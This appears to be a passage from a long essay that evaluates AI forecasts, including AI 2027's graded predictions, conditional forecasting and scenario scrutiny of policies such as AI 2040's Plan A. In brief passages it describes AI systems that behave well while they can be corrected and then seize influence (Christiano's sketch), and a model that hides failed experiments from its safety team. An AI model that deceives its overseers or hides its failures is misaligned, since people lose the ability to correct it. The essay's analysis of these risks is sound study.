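A ranking like this depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. An expert may say that an event would change their mind and then find reasons to ignore it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed events against real changes in belief. The researchers gave eight language models news articles about 293 questions from a prediction market, where prices reflect traders' estimates of the odds. For each question, a model proposed one event that would be settled within a 30-day window. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the event was settled with its average price in the 24 hours after.

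More capable models proposed more informative events, with a correlation of 0.90. But the best three models, all from early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the weaker ones didn't clearly beat it. The measure may score models slightly too low, because traders often anticipate an event and adjust the price days earlier. It can also credit a model for a price change that unrelated news caused. Still, it tests something that experts' own estimates cannot. Good intermediate events seem to be hard to find.

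### Conditional forecasts and the effects of decisions

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single estimates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the report recommends preparing for the early arrival of AGI the same way. It also suggests signs that should prompt a government to revisit its assumptions, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

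Language models wrote most of the text, using outlines from the lead researcher. The human authors found invented citations and outdated facts in the drafts, and each of them checked every reference. The report gathers existing work and presents no new data, so its advice depends on the strength of its arguments.

One of these arguments is that politicians ignore forecasts because forecasts don't show what a political decision would change. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help a minister who wants to know whether a policy would lower it to 10%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

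A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show what a policy would do. Suppose forecasters think Larkfield has a 40% chance of automating its research if the government introduces licensing in 2027, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. They may still believe that licensing slows research down, but expect the government to introduce it only if AI is already improving alarmingly fast, which would make automation more likely. An official who read the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of licensing would conclude that licensing speeds up automation.

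Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests adding the other causes to the question as a partial solution. Forecasters would compare licensing with no licensing in futures where AI is improving fast, and again in futures where it isn't. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about, but an AI forecaster could handle them. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

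### Deciding which scenario came true

Most conditional forecasts are never tested because their conditions don't come true. If the economists are right that rapid progress has a 14% chance, there is an 86% chance that their growth forecasts for that scenario will never be tested. If AI progress in 2030 looks rapid in software but slow in robotics, researchers will first have to agree on whether the condition was met. LEAP will settle this for scoring by a panel vote, though the vote can't show whether the panel chose the right scenario.

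Another approach is to attach precise questions to a scenario. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, published two AI scenarios for 2035, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing experts. In one, societies get many of AGI's benefits from powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the other, they develop decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Metaculus hosts forecasting questions about important milestones in each scenario. A $5,000 prize for the best comments on these questions encourages people to explain their reasoning but doesn't reward accurate forecasts.

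Milestones are much easier to judge than a whole scenario, but their probabilities only limit how likely the scenario is. By the conjunction rule, a scenario that requires three milestones with chances of 60%, 40% and 30% can't be more than 30% likely, and it could be impossible if the milestones rule one another out. Conditional estimates would narrow this range. For instance, the chance that powerful AI tools spread without autonomous agents depends more on whether people who have the tools would still choose not to build agents than on the chance of either development alone.

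## Scenario forecasts checked against events

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one unfinished scenario forecast about AI and later helped write a full one, and both are now old enough to compare with events. *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) stops while AI is still a fairly ordinary technology, whereas *AI 2027* (2025) continues to superintelligence.

### An unfinished forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for a workshop on vignettes while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He worked forward a year at a time from 2022 to avoid the usual practice of choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it. He thought that writing out a concrete example could show the writer that a possibility was more or less plausible than it had seemed. Most serious discussion of AI's future was abstract, and he thought it neglected stories. The closest existing work, a set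 of stories about AI catastrophe by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had almost no dates, durations or numbers.

He found the scenario hard to write, and at several points he included something that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce a scenario from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. This standard is reasonable because any detailed five-year forecast will contain errors, and counting them means little without another forecast to compare. It is also easy to meet, since few people wrote anything similar in 2021.

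Kokotajlo published the years up to 2026 to get feedback. He planned to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but by his own account he lost his nerve. The published part has a clear sequence of events and dates, so it is partial mainly because it stops early.

The website of *AI 2027* says that the earlier scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. It lists four successes, all predicted more than a year before the release of ChatGPT:

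- chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers
- inference scaling, which means using more computing power for each answer
- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

The correct forecasts are impressive, particularly the one about export controls, which depended on a political decision. But the website doesn't list the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than the scenario suggested. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team had "no illusions" about being as lucky a second time.

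Stopping at 2026 also made the forecast easier to get right. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than the earlier scenario had when he wrote it. The earlier scenario mostly extended existing AI trends and worked out their effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, then depicts AI rapidly improving itself.

### Writing *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained the motive in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team didn't think there were any good scenarios that tried to follow events through to the end. It wrote forward until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over.

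"AI 2027" says its writers weren't aiming for a particular ending. The first one they finished is now called "race". They then wrote "slowdown" to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and revised it several times. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and about 25 role-play exercises informed the story. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the team cut many subplots. Separate research supplements explain the forecasts behind the story, including when AI will automate coding, how fast takeoff will be, and what goals AI systems might have.

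In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and the US government starts to bring AI companies under its influence. AI passes human ability around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Nearly everything readers have been able to check so far therefore comes from the build-up.

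*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because that was its authors' most likely year, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 43% in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A story set in the most likely year will probably be too fast, even if the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the team's timelines model gave December 2028. Both should have expected events to run somewhat behind the story.

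### The first grading

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast.

In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached the same valuation in October, about six months after publication. By this measure, actual progress was estimated at 44% of the scenario's pace.

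| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Growth in computing power was also mostly on pace. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very uncertain about this because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

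Whether coding progress kept pace with the scenario depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. This length was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. However, their published graph of the expected growth contained an error, and the length was growing at only 66% of the pace shown there.

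Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They got a range of 58% to 66% by averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that it prefers the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it is less interested in how much computing power companies have than in what AI can do with it.

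That is a good reason, and it also counts against the forecast itself. If the seven predictions about computing power had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only about 53%, given the overall mean of 75%. The direct average therefore hides how far behind some of the other measures were.

The choice matters because the authors use the pace to adjust their forecasts. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and December 2027 is 32 months after. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become about 32 and 49 months:

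21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

Full automation of coding would come in about May 2027 at 84% and about April 2028 at 58%. The choice of averaging method alone moves the date by about 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

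One advantage of a full scenario is that readers can adjust its later dates by measuring how far events have fallen behind its earlier ones. *What 2026 Looks Like* gives no date for automated coding or superintelligence, so measuring its pace wouldn't tell anyone when to expect either. But the adjustment needs only the later dates, which a one-page timeline could provide without a story. The adjustment also assumes that events will keep falling behind at the same rate, which is doubtful for a scenario in which progress suddenly accelerates.

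### Grading the prose

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Broadly as the scenario predicted, general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents began to transform programming. One clear error was its prediction that competitors would trail the leading company by three to nine months. The gap between the top American companies was at most about two months.

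Other passages are harder to grade. The scenario describes companies writing a document of goals and rules to guide a model's behaviour, but its authors admit that companies were already doing this when it was published. It also predicts that deployed models will no longer cause incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, unless a user encourages them. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a potential counterexample but couldn't decide how much it counted, because users had partly prompted the behaviour.

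A reader raised another problem in the comments. The scenario says that companies "frequently" update their models, and this was graded as accurate because new releases had become more common. The reader had taken "frequently" to mean something closer to daily or weekly training on the latest news, and under that interpretation the prediction failed. A vague sentence can be graded as accurate after almost any outcome, and a long narrative contains many vague sentences.

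### Does 65% hide the important failure?

A 2026 review in Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up its own development, which the authors call uplift. Their own grading gave uplift only 17%, while the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% figure measures the pace of change, not the level reached. Since publishing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so the score left out the growth from that lower starting point.

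An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the authors expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.30 at the start of the period and 1.60 at the end. They later decide that the factor was 1.10 at the start and 1.35 at the end. The revised increase is 0.25, which is 83% of the predicted 0.30. But the increase is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction, if it is measured from the original starting estimate of 1.30.

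The reply is convincing about the rate of growth, but the lower level still matters. In the scenario, the takeoff begins once AI contributes enough to research, so a lower starting point delays it even if growth is as fast as expected. Uplift is also the measure the authors can't observe directly, and they call their figure an educated guess.

Kokotajlo and the newsletter's author also disagreed about revenue. In the grading, revenue and valuation had a combined pace of 80%. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue alone must have been at about 116%. Lifland added in the comments that revenue had since moved further ahead and that valuation had caught up. Kokotajlo considers revenue good evidence of AI's real-world abilities. The newsletter's author agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but found it low given how well AI performs on benchmarks. This suggests that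 companies have trouble putting AI's abilities to use, a difficulty the scenario might underestimate.

### Scorecards by outsiders

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario more harshly than an outside review did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and it put progress about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was then about six months old, so progress was running at roughly 83% of the predicted pace, well above the 65% that Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated a few months later.

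A reader in Hamburg with no connection to the authors runs a larger tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather evidence regularly, and the reader approves every change of status by hand. These were the results in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. The share rises to 61% (27 of 44) without the predictions that aren't testable yet, and to 87% (27 of 31) without the emerging ones as well. All three percentages are correct, so readers learn little from a headline figure like "half of the predictions are on track" unless they know how the rest were classified.

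According to the tracker, most of the predicted AI capabilities arrived later than the scenario said, while several developments in security and government came earlier, a difference that an overall pace would not show. In the scenario, a model becomes able to find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities in early 2027. The tracker counts this as happening about a year early, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Events therefore happened in a different order than in the scenario, which matters to a government that planned to prepare for cyberattacks only after other capabilities had arrived.

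The tracker's grades aren't fully independent, because its creator checks them against outside sources that include the authors' own grading.

Another scorecard covers *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible and describes what might follow, but it is much less of a continuous story than *AI 2027*. Two years later, a reviewer graded eight of its main predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open, and two were too early to grade. The three on track were about AI's ability at knowledge work, growth in the computing power and efficiency behind AI, and investment in the industry.

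The failed prediction was that open models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. In mid-2026, Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The reviewer admitted that the verdict depends on how one reads the essay. The best models were still proprietary, so a narrow version of the claim had held up. The reviewer judged the broader version because Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down AI secrets depends on it.

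A prediction's weight should depend more on how much the argument relies on it than on how easy it is to score. Three correct predictions about growth do little to support Aschenbrenner's policy advice if the one about secrecy is wrong. The reviewer also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. For example, the verdict on open models would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations.

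### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The authors had moved away from the scenario's dates shortly before the February grading. The blogger titotal had criticised their original timelines model in 2025, and Lifland conceded that the resulting changes might move their median significantly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model. A significant part of the difference came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

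The forecasts then moved back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported the first change in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported the second in August. The milestone in the next table is an "automated coder", an AI so good at software engineering that a leading company would rather lose all its human engineers than stop using it.

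| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the main reason was that AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

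The August update also graded *AI 2027* again and put progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The two gradings are not directly comparable because the AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 predictions about benchmark scores, where progress had been far behind schedule, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where it had mostly been on pace. The first change would tend to raise the average and the second to lower it. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a record of the scenario's accuracy should include them.

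The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. The team thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it picked the wrong survey. It may be right, but no one proposed replacing the measures on which the scenario did well.

The story for mid-2026 also has a chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority. The authors said in August that this doesn't seem to have happened, but the chapter was right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. A single average pace can't represent both results.

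In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own model, updated less than three months before, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the group.

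All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

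The five-month lead is sensitive to METR's estimate, which covers only one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, it contributes a factor of about 1.7 to a twofold speed-up but only about 1.2 to a 1.3-fold one. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also tried several other methods. Most put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027, but one that extrapolated employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

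In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the authors were right to shorten their timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that many people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was moving.

This history makes it hard to give *AI 2027* a final grade. In February, AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind schedule, but nine months later a closely related measure was ahead. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The original story predicted the acceleration better than the more careful model that replaced it, which may reflect good judgement about how AI research works or luck in choosing a year.

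### Forecasts made without a story

If writing a story improves forecasts, the forecasts in *AI 2027* should have been more accurate than those of similar people who only answered questions. The nearest comparison is a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
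|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

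Like *AI 2027*, the survey's forecasters expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified and more public concern about AI than occurred. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, since its forecast of $18 billion for one company was higher than the survey's median for three companies combined. But it came out in April 2025, when more recent information was available. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

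The two groups were not independent. AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. The shared errors are therefore unsurprising, and they suggest that the authors' general outlook influenced these numbers more than the story did.

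Todd compared a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate, relying on its authors' estimate of 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

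The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

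Todd's explanation is that progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, while actual progress followed the new one. On this account, any forecaster who assumed the faster trend would continue would have done well, with or without a scenario. Leaders of AI companies mostly assumed this, and they were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

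*AI 2027* was more accurate than many forecasts that had no story, but so were short statements by executives. The team behind it was unusually willing to believe in fast progress, which may be the main reason its early dates were accurate. If writing the story helped the team believe in fast progress, the scenario method deserves some of the credit. However, Kokotajlo already expected AGI in 2027 when the writing began, and his median estimate had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out.

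### Why many correct predictions may be little evidence

A scenario with 53 predictions can seem to offer 53 tests, but many of its predictions succeed or fail together. More investment buys more chips, which lead to better models and then to more revenue. If *n* predictions all have the same correlation *r* with one another, averaging their errors is only as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

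independent ones. For the 15 predictions in the February grading, a correlation of 0.5 would give 15 ÷ 8, or about two independent tests. For the tracker's 53, a correlation of 0.3 would give about three. Nobody has measured the real correlations, so these numbers are only illustrations, but adding more details of the same kind clearly does little to make the test stricter.

The correct predictions may also fit a different account of the future equally well. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories: AI improves steadily until early 2027, and then it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. The first can come true without the second, because workers spend much of their time on awkward tasks that benchmarks don't cover.

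The early events in a scenario can provide little evidence about the later ones. Suppose a forecaster considers a rapid takeoff and a slow spread of AI equally likely. If the events of 2025 had a 60% chance under the rapid view and a 50% chance under the slow one, then by Bayes' rule, seeing them raises the probability of a rapid takeoff only from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected AI to outperform all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group was right about the longer term.

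Second Thoughts went further and argued that the two views predict nearly the same things until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, saying that there would be evidence before then but that it would need careful interpretation. METR's November estimate is probably the best example so far, because it directly concerns whether AI is accelerating AI research, which the rapid story depends on. A company's valuation could rise for many other reasons. METR's estimate still doesn't show what happens next. AI could double the speed of research and then run into a shortage of chips, as it does for a time in the paragraph about Larkfield.

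People who check a scenario should give the most weight to predictions that conflict with those of rival accounts. When Kokotajlo asked one critic of *AI 2027* for a rival scenario, the critic replied that superhuman AI engineers would not exist before 2030. This prediction directly contradicts *AI 2027*, so it is a much better test of the scenario than another benchmark score.

None of this shows whether a finished scenario forecasts better than an unfinished one. Kokotajlo wrote the unfinished 2021 scenario alone and with less effort, whereas *AI 2027* had five authors and far more reviewers. Comparing the two on 2025 and 2026, the years both describe, is still unfair because *AI 2027* drew on almost four more years of information. People also know about the 2021 scenario partly because it did well, and unsuccessful ones from that year may have disappeared without anybody grading them.

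Scenario writers could run a better test on themselves when they next write a forecast. Before drafting, each would record dates and probabilities for perhaps 30 events, including some on which critics disagree. They would answer the same questions after the first few chapters and again after the ending, without seeing new data in between. Scoring all three sets once the outcomes are known would show whether writing the story had improved their forecasts, and whether most of the improvement had come before they reached the end.

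## Scenarios written to test a policy or a claim

Writing a scenario requires the writer to explain how an argument would work in one particular case. This can expose a weak argument in an afternoon, although readers may wait years to learn whether the forecast was right. Most of the evidence for this benefit comes from writers and critics describing what they found. Their accounts show that a scenario led someone to a problem, but seldom show whether a shorter scenario or a good list of questions would have revealed it too.

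### Vignettes and their critics

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes an effort to collect vignettes, which are short, concrete stories of how AI development might go. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, wanted to check whether abstract views have a plausible concrete form, especially predictions of human extinction and proposals for avoiding it. It also hoped to improve people's intuitions, notice recurring themes, and reduce bias by covering more possible futures.

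Participants write a draft, ask others whether it is realistic, revise it, and repeat until the complaints die down. In June 2021, Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised a two-day online session along these lines, for which Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. Their announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), said that participants needed neither literary talent nor realistic views about the future, and that they could come just to criticise. It included sample criticisms, such as asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations had promised each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

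Both criticisms point to a missing cause. The writer may be able to supply one in a sentence or two, or may fail to find one. Short drafts suit this process because they are easy to abandon. A critic can object to the third sentence of a 300-word story before the writer has spent a month building on it.

The rule for stopping is weaker, because complaints may die down when the critics are tired or share the writer's assumptions, as well as when the story has become realistic. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about. If most participants fear the same thing, many of the stories will be about it, which makes it harder for the project to reduce bias.

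### What one sketch can establish

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), among the best-known short accounts of AI failure, sketches two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and the results gradually drift away from what people want. People slowly lose the ability to steer society, without anyone attacking them. In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as people can correct them. Then a crisis such as a war sets off failures in many systems at once, and people can't regain control.

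Christiano describes two coherent scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe without a single malicious system suddenly seizing power. Either one is enough to refute the claim that a catastrophe would require such a takeover. The scenarios are also specific enough for critics to challenge their details, for instance by asking why voters wouldn't notice that the streets had become more dangerous while the crime figures improved.

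The sketches can't show that either failure is likely, because a story with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening is as good a counterexample as one with a one-in-two chance. A claim that something can't happen is therefore much easier to test with a sketch than a claim that it usually won't.

Even a sketch used as a counterexample works only if someone could fill its gaps. A reader of the workshop announcement posted a vignette in which AI learns to generate irresistible ideologies, politics crowds out research, chip quality falls, and society loses the technology for many years. This seems to show that AI progress could end without a ban or a physical disaster. But in the vignette, the technology is lost because its developers never shared it widely, and a critic could ask why nobody kept a copy. If there is no good answer, the vignette doesn't show that progress could end this way.

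### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed a similar test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. The author of a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best given what the others do. The organisation lists six faults that this can expose. The examples below are its own, with the questions shortened or reworded:

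| Fault | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to shared values | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | What would this look like in practice? |
| Bad analogy | Retraining workers whom AGI replaces | Why couldn't AI do the new jobs too? |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | What does the winner do with its lead? |
| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Why wouldn't countries look for ways out? |
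| Inconsistency | An early pause in AI development | Does the technology to verify it exist yet? |
| Missing the main problem | Making AI developers liable for harm | Does liability help a company that can't trust its AI and has a rival two months behind? |

Anyone could put these questions to a proposal one sentence long. Writing a scenario mainly makes people more likely to think of them.

The inconsistency, the missing verification technology, is the only example the AI Futures Project says it found by writing. The other five are deliberately simplified versions of proposals that other people might make. A sketch that left out the order of events would have hidden the verification problem, however detailed it was otherwise.

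The same test works on the Larkfield story. Suppose a legislator wants a law that makes every AI developer send the government weekly reports. In September 2028, Larkfield's safety team discovers that the model has been hiding failed experiments, and an official reads about it within a week. If the official can't stop the research, the board faces the same choice as before, and the law has changed only who knows about the problem. The legislator then knows to add a power to halt research to the bill, or at least to explain how the official's knowledge would sway the board.

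Some policies aim only to help a little, so they won't change how a story ends. For these, the AI Futures Project suggests finding a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it. This is useful because it makes the writer consider likelihood, which a single success story doesn't require.

A reader objected to the equilibrium question, arguing that some leaders act on ego or whim rather than in their country's interest. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interests but wants writers to give the reason when they don't. That requirement seems right for a plan that depends on an unusually wise leader. It helps less with a leader who might wreck the plan in a fit of temper, because the writer could put such a fit almost anywhere in the scenario.

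A plausible success story doesn't show that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares asking for such a story to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm. A blueprint lets the client reject unrealistic bids, but it isn't enough to win the contract. To illustrate how informative each result might be, suppose half of all proposed policies are good, and writers can find a plausible success story for 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. A policy with a plausible story is then 60% likely to be good (0.45 ÷ 0.75), while a policy without one is 80% likely to be bad (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

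Now suppose the writers have only one page, which makes it easier to skip over problems, so that 95% of good policies and 80% of bad ones pass. With these numbers, a policy that fails is still 80% likely to be bad (0.10 ÷ 0.125), the same as with the long test. But the short test catches only half as many bad policies, and passing it is weaker evidence that a policy is good. This fits the AI Futures Project's remark that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

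Besides false confidence and attachment to one scenario, the organisation concedes two other drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, and policymakers need longer to read a story than a list of principles. A one-page scenario should reduce both. It may not reduce false confidence, because a shorter scenario skips over more, and the experiments on imagining outcomes suggest that a writer can become attached to a future imagined in hardly any detail.

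### *AI 2040* as the full version

The AI Futures Project then applied the test to a plan of its own in *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which appeared on 9 July 2026 after taking up most of the organisation's time for a year. It has six authors and more than a dozen supplements, on subjects including verification, secret AI projects and the economy.

In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They track down nearly all AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and make AI research public. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, and development pauses there while researchers work on making it trustworthy. The move to superintelligence begins in 2040, about ten years later than it would have without the deal.

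*Plan A* recommends that governments adopt its plan but doesn't expect them to, and it predicts only what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rule for each country's behavior in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that the US makes good choices, but every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the US when it has reason to.

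This rule prevents the easiest kind of cheating, which is to make everyone cooperate because the plot requires it. However, a believable scenario under this rule may show that China could accept such a deal, but it can't show that an American president would offer one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consulting company's guide to the scenario, reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. The summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5% to 20% for the broader category of Plan A "or something like it".

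### Four shorter alternatives

*AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four other ways the US could respond, but describes those much more briefly. The next table draws on Hamamoto's account. The estimates in the fourth column are by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, and assume that someone attempts the plan starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

| Plan | What the US does | How far the story goes | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of happening |
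|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | Year by year to 2040 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety | An appendix, to a crisis in 2031 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | An appendix, then the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races to superintelligence | An appendix, then the race ending of *AI 2027* | 25% | 25–50% |
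| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier AI development | An appendix, mostly to 2030 | No estimate | Counted under "other" |
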